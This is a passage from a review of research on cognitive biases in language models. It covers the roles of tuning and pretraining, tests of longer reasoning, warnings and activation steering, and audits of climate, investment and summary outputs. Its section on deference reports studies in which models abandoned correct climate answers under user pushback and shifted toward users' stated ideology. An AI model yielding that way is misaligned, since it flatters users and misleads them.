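| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
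| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The certainty and belief scores are higher after tuning in all three families, although the rise in the certainty score from T5 to Flan-T5 is not statistically significant. The decoy results are mixed. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 when the target was the more expensive product. It chose that product nearly every time even without a decoy, so adding one could not raise that share, and the score fell because the model sometimes chose the decoy itself.

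### Low scores from models that ignore the question

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies biases. But a base model can also have a bias score near zero because its answers don't depend on the options.

GPT-3's base model scored −0.15 and −0.17 on the decoy questions, close to what a model would score by always picking the last option. Because the researchers presented the options in every order, such a model would choose the target in half of the questions with two options and a third of the questions with three, which gives a score of 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17. The researchers confirm that the base model chose the last option almost every time. Random guessing would give the same score. On the certainty questions, always picking the last option or guessing at random would produce a score of 0, which is what the model got. A model that calls every argument valid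 would score 0 on both belief measures.

Within the GPT-3 series, the models that judged the arguments more accurately also showed more belief bias. The pattern was similar for the trick questions. Tuning may therefore increase bias partly by making models better at the task.

If the base models only lack practice with the format, a few examples should help. Itzhak and colleagues tried this with neutral examples, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. The base models' scores stayed low, except that Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 its tuned version scored without examples. The examples also raised the tuned version's score, so they may not have closed the gap, but the base model evidently had a certainty effect that didn't show up with the original prompt.

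Indecision can also make a model's bias look smaller. In Huang's formula for yes-no bias, an undecided model with a susceptibility ($m$) of −0.3 has a measured bias of −0.635 if its answers switch abruptly ($s$ = 0.2), but only −0.075 if they change gradually ($s$ = 2). If tuning lowered $s$ from 2 to 0.2, making the model more decisive, and changed nothing else, the bias would appear to grow more than eightfold. This distortion affects measurements based on answer probabilities or repeated random answers, but not those that count only the most probable answer.

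The same doubt applies to Llama 3.1's base model in Cheung and colleagues' study, because a model that answered every dilemma at random would show neither omission bias nor yes-no bias. Reporting how consistently the model favoured one outcome would help to distinguish random answers from stable ones.

Centaur's lack of bias is less likely to reflect confusion about the task, because the model has learned the format of psychology experiments. But its training rewards matching the spread of people's choices, so its probabilities should stay close to even on a dilemma that divides people. That makes a strong bias in either direction less likely.

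### Tuning the same model three times

Comparing one base model with one tuned version has another weakness, because tuning involves chance. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured the effect of this chance in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two base models with public training data, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and Google's 11-billion-parameter T5, and tuned each three times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters added for tuning. They scored the tuned models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

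Some scores changed sign from one seed to another. OLMo's status quo bias was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in the three runs. T5's tendency to favour its own group was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed at 45% to 46% for OLMo and 51% for T5. Models tuned with different seeds can therefore have similar MMLU accuracy but quite different biases.

Itzhak and colleagues argue that averaging scores across random seeds recovers a stable pattern. These averages correlated with the scores of the tuned versions released by the models' developers, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers also count the bias as preserved in about two thirds of cases, but in many of those both scores are close to zero. The developers' version of OLMo had 11 scores that clearly differed from zero by the paper's threshold, and only four of these had the same direction in a majority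 of the seeds. The mismatch could be due to chance or to differences in training. To save computing time, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and they cut T5's tuning data from 15 million examples to 350,000.

Cheung and colleagues found the same two biases in chat models from other developers, so the biases in Llama's chat model are less likely to be due to chance.

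### Swapping the instruction data

Tuned models from different developers differ in both their base model and their tuning data, so comparing them cannot show which causes a difference in bias. Itzhak and colleagues separated the two by swapping the tuning data between models. OLMo had originally been tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan-T5 on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset with three seeds per combination, giving 12 models.

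If the tuning data determine a bias, the models tuned on Tulu-2 should have similar scores, and so should those tuned on Flan. If the base model determines it, the two versions of OLMo should still have similar scores after the swap, and so should the two versions of T5. The table shows average scores over the three seeds for five of the 32 biases.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
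|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Belief bias depends mainly on the base model. Changing the tuning dataset changes the score by 0.02 or 0.03, while changing the base model changes it by about 0.3. Framing seems to follow the same pattern, but the developers' own tuned versions, OLMo at 0.35 and Flan-T5 at 0.44, do not confirm it. Loss aversion instead varies with the tuning dataset. All six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than all six tuned on Flan, although one such pattern among 32 biases could be a coincidence.

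To compare the overall patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. They then grouped the models by base or by dataset and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. For a single model this is

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\, d_{\text{other}})}$$

where $d_{\text{own}}$ is its average distance from the rest of its group and $d_{\text{other}}$ its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

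The average was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by dataset and 0.014 when grouped at random. Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. An algorithm also sorted the models into two groups using more detailed scores for each scenario, without any information about their training. Its groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

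The base model therefore matters more than the choice of dataset, but 0.104 is still close to 0. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases, so sharing a base brought two models only about 11% closer. Sharing a dataset brought them about 4% closer. The differences between seeds suggest that much of the remaining distance is random variation.

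Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that other groups had tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. These models were fully tuned, so the tuning shortcut in the main experiment probably did not cause the pattern. But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

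### How tuning and pretraining can both be responsible

Cheung and colleagues attribute the biases they found to tuning, while *Planted in Pretraining* concludes that biases come mainly from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to because the studies made different comparisons. Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after tuning. *Planted in Pretraining* compared tuned models with one another, so its results can explain why the models' biases differ but not why they share some.

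If tuning of any kind made every model 30 percentage points more likely to choose inaction, all 12 models in the swap would shift equally and the distances between them would not change. Judging by the clustering, the bias would still seem to come from the base model, even though tuning had caused the whole shift. Omission bias could well be an effect of this sort, since it appeared in chat models from three developers.

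The belief-bias scores also show that pretraining and tuning can both contribute to the same bias. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. The developers' tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. Tuning made the bias visible, and the swap suggests that the base model determined its direction. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias, a tendency that a model acquires in pretraining and that tuning reveals.

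The latent bias is a hypothesis, because the researchers measured only the models' answers. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so their base models could respond differently to the same tuning data for reasons unrelated to what they learned from text. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in these respects, so the result for the six additional models is helpful despite their small number.

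The studies also tested different biases, as neither paper by Itzhak and colleagues measured omission bias or yes-no bias. Of the 32 biases they tested, the closest is status quo bias, but its scores varied too much between seeds to identify a source. Researchers could investigate what causes the bias in moral dilemmas by giving Cheung and colleagues' questions to the 12 swapped models and both base models. A preference for inaction that appeared in all 12 but in neither base model would be strong evidence that tuning in general causes it. If it appeared only after tuning on Tulu-2, the conversational data would be the more likely cause.

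### Instructions or human preferences

Instruction tuning and training on human preferences, the two parts of chat tuning, could have different effects. Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B Instruct had only instruction tuning, yet both had more belief bias than their base models. This bias can therefore increase without training on human preferences.

Tuning for chat may strengthen biases. OpenAI trained davinci-002 on instructions and davinci-003 on human feedback as well. From davinci-002 to davinci-003, the certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67, and the belief score for invalid arguments rose from 0.55 to 0.65. Itzhak and colleagues present this as evidence that human feedback amplifies bias, but acknowledge in their limitations that OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the training to isolate the effect of human feedback.

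The evidence on omission bias does not separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of training on human ratings. Llama 3.1's chat model had both, so Maier's explanation based on human ratings is one possibility among several. Instruction data could also teach caution if the example answers often advise against drastic steps. Testing a model after each stage of tuning would show when the preference for inaction appears.

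Researchers could do the same for pretraining, using copies of the base model saved along the way. Itzhak and colleagues suggest tracking bias scores throughout pretraining to detect biases early. Scores from the untuned copies might reveal little, though, since even finished base models often score close to zero. It would be better to briefly tune each copy on the same instruction data before measuring its bias. If a bias then appeared only in copies saved after a certain point, something the model learned around that point probably made it possible.

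## Whether longer reasoning, warnings or other interventions reduce the biases

If tuning can add a bias to a model, using the finished model differently might remove it. The simplest options are to let the model reason for longer or to add a warning about the bias to the prompt.

Theories of fast and slow thinking attribute biases such as anchoring and framing to quick, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can override. If a model's written reasoning works like human deliberation, longer reasoning should reduce bias. The evidence so far is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning halved omission bias in OMIT but more than doubled action bias, while in Huang's study it removed much of the largest yes-no biases.

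### A direct test of longer reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the prediction on 30 scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing project because of past investment). Each model answered the control and treatment versions of each scenario ten times at every reasoning setting, for 12,350 calls in total.

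The seven models came from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 counts as two models, one with thinking and one without, while GPT-5.1 counts as one but was tested with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 always reason, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 Instruct. The models within each of those two pairs also differ in training, so the Claude and GPT comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better.

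Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many each model used. The table gives the averages.

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens made little difference to how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used the same amount each time because the service handling the calls converted all three limits into one effort level. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024 limit in 79% of its calls. Kraishan therefore related bias to the tokens used. The models used far fewer tokens than the highest limit allowed, so the results cannot show how 8,000 tokens of reasoning would affect bias.

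The bias score for a scenario is

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average answers to the control and treatment versions, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

The paper does not print its scenarios, so this example is invented. A manager rates a training course from 1 to 7 after reading either that 80% of employees passed (control) or that 20% failed (treatment). People would tend to rate the course lower in the second version, so $k$ is −1. If a model's ratings average 6 in the control and 4 in the treatment, its score is −1 × (4 − 6) / 6, or +0.33. Swapping the two averages gives −0.33, which means the bias is reversed. The size of the bias, $|s|$, is 0.33 in both cases.

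Reasoning did not reduce the size of the biases. The biases were slightly larger with reasoning in all four families, by 0.031 on average (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The average size without reasoning was between 0.24 and 0.29 in the three families for which the paper clearly reports it, so a reduction of more than a few per cent would fall outside the 95% interval. No model's bias reliably shrank as the model used more tokens.

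Reasoning reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's yes-no bias in Huang's study. It may help more with this bias than with anchoring because a model that has already worked out its verdict only has to translate it into "yes" or "no", while an anchor can become part of the reasoning.

### What five scenarios per bias can show

The next table gives the average score for each bias over all models and settings. The p-values are corrected for testing six biases.

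| Bias | Average score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | .197 |
| Availability | −0.035 | .256 |

Only anchoring was in the human direction. Its score of 0.163 is a shift of about 16 percentage points on a budget scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Framing was reliably reversed. Loss aversion had the largest reversed score, but its interval is wide (−0.914 to +0.031) because the five scenarios gave very different results.

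In Kraishan's study, framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation were all reversed in every model. The choice of scenarios alone could produce this agreement, although Kraishan argues otherwise. Every model answered the same five scenarios for each bias, so an odd phrase in one of them could affect all seven models, and adding models or repetitions would not average it out. Kraishan's tests allow for this by treating the five scenarios as the independent observations, which is why the large average for loss aversion is not statistically significant.

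Kraishan also suggests that a model maximising expected value would produce the loss-aversion result. This conflicts with the claim that the two versions of a scenario differ only in an irrelevant feature, because such a model would then answer both the same way and score 0. If expected value explains the shift, the versions must differ in something relevant, and the shift is not a bias.

In another condition, Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models, but the drop narrowly missed significance (p = .057). With only five scenarios, a test that counts how many moved in each direction cannot give a p-value below .0625, even if all five agree. The bigger problem is that the instruction removed only about 9% of the anchoring. The average score fell by 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points on the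 budget scale.

### Warnings and debiasing prompts

A more direct approach is to name the bias and tell the model to resist it. Zaynab Shahid's *Cognitive Mirrors* (October 2026), as described in Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026), tested this on three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model answered ten scenarios per bias, with and without an opening passage that explained the bias and warned against it. The analysis excluded a fourth model because a limit on reply length cut off most of its answers.

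The warning did not reduce the framing effect. Describing a choice as a gain raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and by 54 with it. For anchoring, estimates after a high number were 1.9 times as large as after a low one without the warning, and 1.6 times as large with it. If real, this would be a reduction of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, but it was not statistically significant (p = .15). Ten scenarios are too few to tell whether a warning has a modest effect on anchoring or none.

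In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing instructions on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They sorted biases into four families and used an existing dataset for each. The changes below are in percentage points, and a positive number means less bias.

| Family | What the test measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Picking the first option in opinion questions | +40.5 |
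| Social | Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions | +5.9 |
| Information processing | Choices that depend on the order of two options | −0.9 |
| Judgment | Anchoring, sunk costs, base rates and status quo | −4.4 |

Instructions were most effective at reducing the tendency to choose the first option, but they made the judgment biases slightly worse. The information-processing test concerns the order of options, so its result does not show whether instructions reduce gain-loss framing.

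The large improvement for response bias is hard to interpret because of how the bias is scored. If $p$ is the share of answers that pick the first option, the score is $1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$, which is highest when $p$ is 50%. But many questions have more than two options, so an unbiased model would pick the first one only 36.8% of the time. It would score 0.74, while a model that picked the first option half the time, which is too often, would get a perfect 1. The models initially picked the first option about 78% of the time, so their bias could have fallen substantially, but a perfect score would not mean it was gone.

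*Could you be wrong* (2025) recommends asking a model that question after it answers, and reports that ChatGPT could recognise omission bias in its own output. This could help a user by bringing out considerations that the first answer left out. But a model that reports a bias when prompted may still show it in the next answer. OMIT gives a reason for caution, because having models argue against a tentative answer increased their omission bias.

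### Changing the model's internal activity

Prompts are not the only way to intervene. Huang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They ran pairs of prompts, one encouraging a bias and one discouraging it, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity. This difference is a list of numbers, $\mathbf{v}$, that should point in the direction of the bias. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of it from the activity $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer:

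$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

The strength $\alpha$ (alpha) has to be large enough to affect the answer without damaging the model's other abilities.

Finding the right direction is difficult. In a first attempt, only one prompt in each pair contained a debiasing instruction. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which prompt it had been given more than 99% of the time, but it was mostly detecting whether the instruction was present. The researchers then gave both prompts similar guidance, changing only whether it encouraged or discouraged the bias, and accuracy averaged 97.8%. Even then, the classifier may have been partly detecting the difference between the two pieces of advice rather than the bias itself.

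Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. It lowered Llama's scores on 25 other benchmarks by less than one percentage point. Qwen's scores fell by 19.0 points with steering against judgment biases and by 10.8 points with steering against information-processing biases, because both required much stronger steering.

The control experiments weaken the idea that steering removes a specific bias. Random directions also reduced the measured bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on another. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual answers. Huang and colleagues searched 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model, using 100 samples per family, so the best results would probably be somewhat weaker on new questions. Steering requires access to a model's internals,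 which users of most commercial systems don't have.

### Earlier messages and extra information

Most tests start with an empty conversation, but people often reveal their own biases before asking for a decision. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured how this affects nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Each model answered with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message expressing one of the nine biases. The neutral message separates the effect of having any earlier message from the effect of what the user said.

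| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |

Even a neutral message increased the average size of the biases in seven of the eight models. A biased message had a smaller effect than a neutral one in six models, though for Qwen the difference was not significant. Without the neutral condition, the users' biases would have appeared to cause the increase.

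A user's bias also did not make models especially prone to that same bias. An anchored message, for example, did not increase anchoring more than other biased messages did. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, increased most consistently, whichever bias the user expressed.

Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that a blatantly biased message triggers resistance that models learned in training. They attribute the opposite pattern in Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to training for deliberation. That explanation is doubtful, because Kraishan used DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a model that does not reason.

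The scores also leave out the direction of each bias, so an extra message could raise a model's score just by making its answers less consistent. The paper describes its scoring in two incompatible ways, with the benchmark's formula and with an answer key that gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

Adding relevant information to the prompt can also reduce some biases. Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%, but worsened the tendency to read intentions into ambiguous behaviour by up to 8.8%. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), models from four families judged how misleading and how severe Chinese news headlines were, and the wording affected both judgments. Giving the models the article as well as the headline substantially reduced the effect on severity. When such information exists, adding it is more promising than a warning,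 because the model can then base its answer on something other than the wording.

### Why framing can be reversed in one study and large in another

Kraishan's framing score of −0.336 conflicts with Shahid's 53-point gap, which was in the same direction as the human bias. The conflict with Malberg and colleagues' average of +0.41 is more surprising because both studies used scenarios from the same benchmark. Kraishan suggests that the difference may come from newer models, ten answers per prompt instead of one, or the small sample of scenarios.

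The scoring formulas may also be responsible. The formula in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark measures how far each answer is from a reference point. Kraishan's formula takes $k$ from the benchmark but has no reference points. Suppose a model rates the training course 6 in the control version and 4 in the treatment version. With a reference point of 0 and a $k$ of 1, the benchmark's formula gives (6 − 4) / 6, or +0.33, which is a bias in the human direction. Kraishan's formula with the same $k$ gives (4 − 6) / 6, or −0.33, so the same answers count as a reversed bias.

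For a high anchor, both formulas give the same direction, because the anchor is the reference point and a higher answer is closer to it. Reusing $k$ could therefore leave anchoring in the human direction and reverse other biases in every model, much like the pattern Kraishan found. This is only a possibility, because Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, and the paper does not give the reference points. A simple check would be to run GPT-4o, which scored +0.48 for framing in the original study, through Kraishan's scoring. The finding that reasoning did not shrink the biases would not be affected, because $|s|$ does not depend on $k$.

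Studies also use "framing" for different tasks. The benchmark asks for a rating. Shahid's models answered "yes" or "no", so a small change in a nearly balanced judgment could flip the answer. Knipper and colleagues' questions only require a model to convert a death rate into a survival rate. Kraishan argues that reasoning models' resistance to framing in that study is compatible with a reversed effect, but the questions involve no preference to reverse. In *FramingQA* (2026), a frame is an assumption built into the question. The assumption may be false, and a model that follows a false assumption makes a factual error rather than responding differently to equivalent descriptions.

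Even a single model can give conflicting results on one kind of task. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B the disease problem and a rewritten version about fictional logistics failures. Some prompts named the psychological experiment the model was taking part in, while others presented the same choice as a routine task. The score was the share of sure choices in the gain wording minus the share in the loss wording, which is about 0.50 for people. It was near zero when the prompt did not name the experiment and between 0.619 and 0.787 when it did. Adding one sentence about the model's personality could reverse it.

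The same model's framing effect was therefore variously absent, amplified and reversed. Naming the experiment had a larger effect on the new problem than on the original, so memory of the disease problem's exact text does not fully explain it. The model may have associated the name with the result people usually give. Bose cautions that the name could also act as an indirect instruction.

A warning also names the bias, so it might encourage the typical human answer while telling the model to avoid it, and the two effects could cancel out. Shahid's results do not show whether this happens. A fair test would compare three prompts: one with no warning, one that names the framing effect, and one that tells the model to restate both options in the same terms without naming the effect.

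### Whether a less biased model decides better

Dentella and colleagues question whether the biases these interventions target are worth removing, because human shortcuts often lead to satisfactory decisions. On this view, a bias can be an error in one situation and a sensible adaptation in another. For example, a physician might describe a treatment by its survival rate because the alternatives are worse, so a patient who responds to the positive wording may be picking up useful information.

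One possible policy is to remove human-like biases, on the grounds that they interfere with consistent reasoning and reliable decisions. Another is to keep the biases that work well in practice. Someone would then have to decide what counts as working well, and the answer may differ between cultures, age groups and individual circumstances.

The case for removing biases is stronger for gain-loss framing than this argument suggests. If a physician's wording contains information about the alternatives, the two descriptions aren't equivalent for the patient, so responding to the difference doesn't violate invariance. When the wording is arbitrary, responding to it has no such benefit and can lead to worse choices, as in Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles. Shortcuts also save people time and effort, but a model that can convert a death rate into a survival rate almost instantly needs them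 less.

Dentella and colleagues are still right that removing a bias involves a choice of values. A developer who trains a model to answer the disease problem consistently will also train it to favor either the safe option or the gamble.

Their argument is also more persuasive for anchoring. In Bose's study, anchors had no effect on gpt-oss-120B when the question concerned a real fact, but an almost total effect when it concerned an invented quantity. In the second case, the anchor was the only evidence available, so using it may have been reasonable. A model trained to ignore every number mentioned earlier would do worse whenever the number came from someone who knew the answer.

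Dentella and colleagues do not present a case in which a less biased model made worse decisions. Qwen's loss of up to 19 points under steering shows that removing a bias can damage a model, but the steering method caused the damage, so the loss is not evidence that the bias was useful. Researchers could test whether a bias is useful by having the original and debiased models estimate quantities with known answers, using anchors that are informative in some questions and random in others, and comparing their accuracy.

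## Bias in the advice and summaries that people receive

A bias found on test items matters to users only if it also appears in answers to their own questions and they act on those answers. Researchers test whether it appears through audits, which send models realistic requests, and whether people act on it through experiments in which participants read a model's output before making a decision.

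### Policies already in place

In an October 2026 audit, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested language models for status quo bias, the preference for whatever is already in place. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy and put each to at least six of 11 models, for 54,888 prompts in all.

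The controlled part of the study used policy questions. In one, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers built 24 scenarios from four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They tested each scenario with 100 sizes of trade-off, both as a new plan and as an existing one, and collected 28,800 answers from six models. Another model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one author checked a sample by hand.

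The models supported going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% of the time when it was new. A consistent adviser would support both versions at the same rate, whatever it thought of the plans. The 36-point gap means that in at least 36% of the matched pairs, a model supported the existing plan but not the identical new one.

The audit's other headline figure, 7.5, is an odds ratio. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) presents it as the models being 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course, but the average rate of 70% is only about twice the other average, 34%. The odds ratio calculated from those two averages is about 4.5. The published figure is probably higher because it comes from comparing the two versions within each scenario, which tends to give larger odds ratios than pooling the scenarios.

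The bias towards existing policies appeared whether the policy helped or harmed the climate, so a hidden view on climate cannot explain it. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first will therefore often get advice with the same bias.

People have this bias too. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large representative sample rated a town layout that favours walking and cycling. Participants rated it lower when they read that it was planned than when they read that it was already in place, and this description affected ratings more than whether they regularly cycled or drove. Wynes and colleagues' figures have no matching human group for comparison, so they are not evidence that the models are more biased than the officials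 who might consult them.

A tendency to say "no" could also contribute to the gap. In the wind-turbine example, the staffer asks whether to introduce the new policy or whether to repeal the existing one, so "no" favours the status quo both times. If every question had this form and every answer were clear, "no" would make up 68% of the answers, and Huang's formula for yes-no bias would give −0.36. However, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes both percentages as "yes" answers to the question of whether to proceed. If the models answered that question, a tendency to say "no" would lower both percentages and could not explain the gap between them.

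The finding also conflicts with Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, where models making business decisions tended to favour change. Itzhak and colleagues tuned the same model three times with different random seeds, and its status quo bias changed sign between seeds. The bias may depend on the task more than the consistent pattern across the Waterloo scenarios suggests.

### Cars, recipes and heating

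The audit found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes or home heating. Of the recipes, 36% were vegetarian and another 4% vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. Whether these shares are high or low depends on the comparison, but Anthropocene Magazine notes that they roughly match current habits.

The car results are harder to interpret. Models recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where sales are high, than to users in Canada. But in almost every region, they recommended electric cars less often than people there buy them. Wynes and colleagues suggest that the training data may be out of date. In that case, the recommendations could simply reflect older sales rates, with no added bias toward what is normal.

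Models were also about four times as likely to recommend an electric car to someone whose previous car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. This could be deference to the user's earlier choice, or it could be sensible advice, because someone who has owned an electric car may already have a home charger and has some idea of whether the range is sufficient.

### Status quo bias, omission bias and deference

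Keeping things as they are usually requires no action and often matches what the user has already chosen, so status quo bias, omission bias and deference to the user tend to produce the same advice. The table separates them using an invented example in which a city official asks a chatbot about an existing heat pump subsidy.

| Situation | Status quo bias | Omission bias | Deference to the official |
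|---|---|---|---|
| The subsidy continues unless the city repeals it, and the official wants to end it | Keep | Keep | End |
| The subsidy lapses unless the city renews it, and the official wants to keep it | Keep | End | Keep |
| The subsidy lapses unless the city renews it, and the official wants to end it | Keep | End | End |

In the published policy examples, an existing policy continues unless someone repeals it. Status quo bias and omission bias would both lead to keeping the policy, so the audit's results could reflect either. Scenarios in which a policy is about to expire would distinguish the two biases, because doing nothing would then lead to a change.

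Deference to the user could favor either repealing a policy or keeping it. Someone who asks whether to repeal a policy is presumably thinking of repealing it, so deferring to that plan would have produced more recommendations to repeal. But the policy may also be the user's own earlier decision, and deferring to that decision would favor keeping it. The University of Waterloo takes this second view, describing the result as models reinforcing decisions that users had already made. A test could vary who adopted the policy and what the user now thinks of it.

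Other studies suggest that models defer to users enough to matter. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that models' answers about the environment shifted towards the user's stated ideology. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* covers a University College London study in which models answered simple climate science questions correctly around 90% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing correct answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a score from a single prompt mixes a model's own disposition with its accommodation to the kind of person who seems to be asking. It recommends varying the asker's identity and reporting both the disposition and the accommodation.

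### Investment assessments

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, tested gain-loss wording in investing, where firms already use language models. For its *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. The prompts covered ten investment scenarios and gave the same financial information in positive and negative wording. In one scenario, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), the researchers told the models either that a firm had kept 77% of its clients in a year or that it had lost 23%.

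This is a proper test of invariance, because each figure implies the other. Wording had the strongest and most consistent effect on assessments of client retention and drawdowns (falls in an investment's value from its peak). Its effects were weaker or less consistent in the other scenarios, which included credit defaults and stress tests, so an analyst cannot apply one average to every task.

Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor defining framing bias in the prompt significantly reduced the effect. Shahid likewise found that a warning left the framing effect unchanged. Prompts that presented both the positive and the negative perspective worked best. A separate model that detected and rewrote one-sided prompts also helped in most tests, though less than manual rewriting did.

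The institute concludes that human oversight is the most effective safeguard, but the experiment supports giving a model both figures, which a template could do without anyone reviewing the output. A prompt that contains both perspectives is nearly the same whichever wording it started from, so the two versions should almost automatically get similar scores. The experiment also provides no evidence that the balanced score is right, because the scenarios were hypothetical and had no outcomes to compare it with.

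### Summaries that change the tone

A model can also introduce framing when it summarises a text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. They used GPT-4o mini to label each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted how often the label changed.

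The average rate across reviews and interviews was 26.42%, although UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes it as a figure for reviews. Reviews alone averaged 22.4%, with a range of 14.5% to 34.5% among the six models. Interviews averaged 30.5%, with a range of 21.9% to 45.9%.

Most of the changes were mild. The next table breaks down the changes in review summaries for the four models in the first version of Alessa and colleagues' paper.

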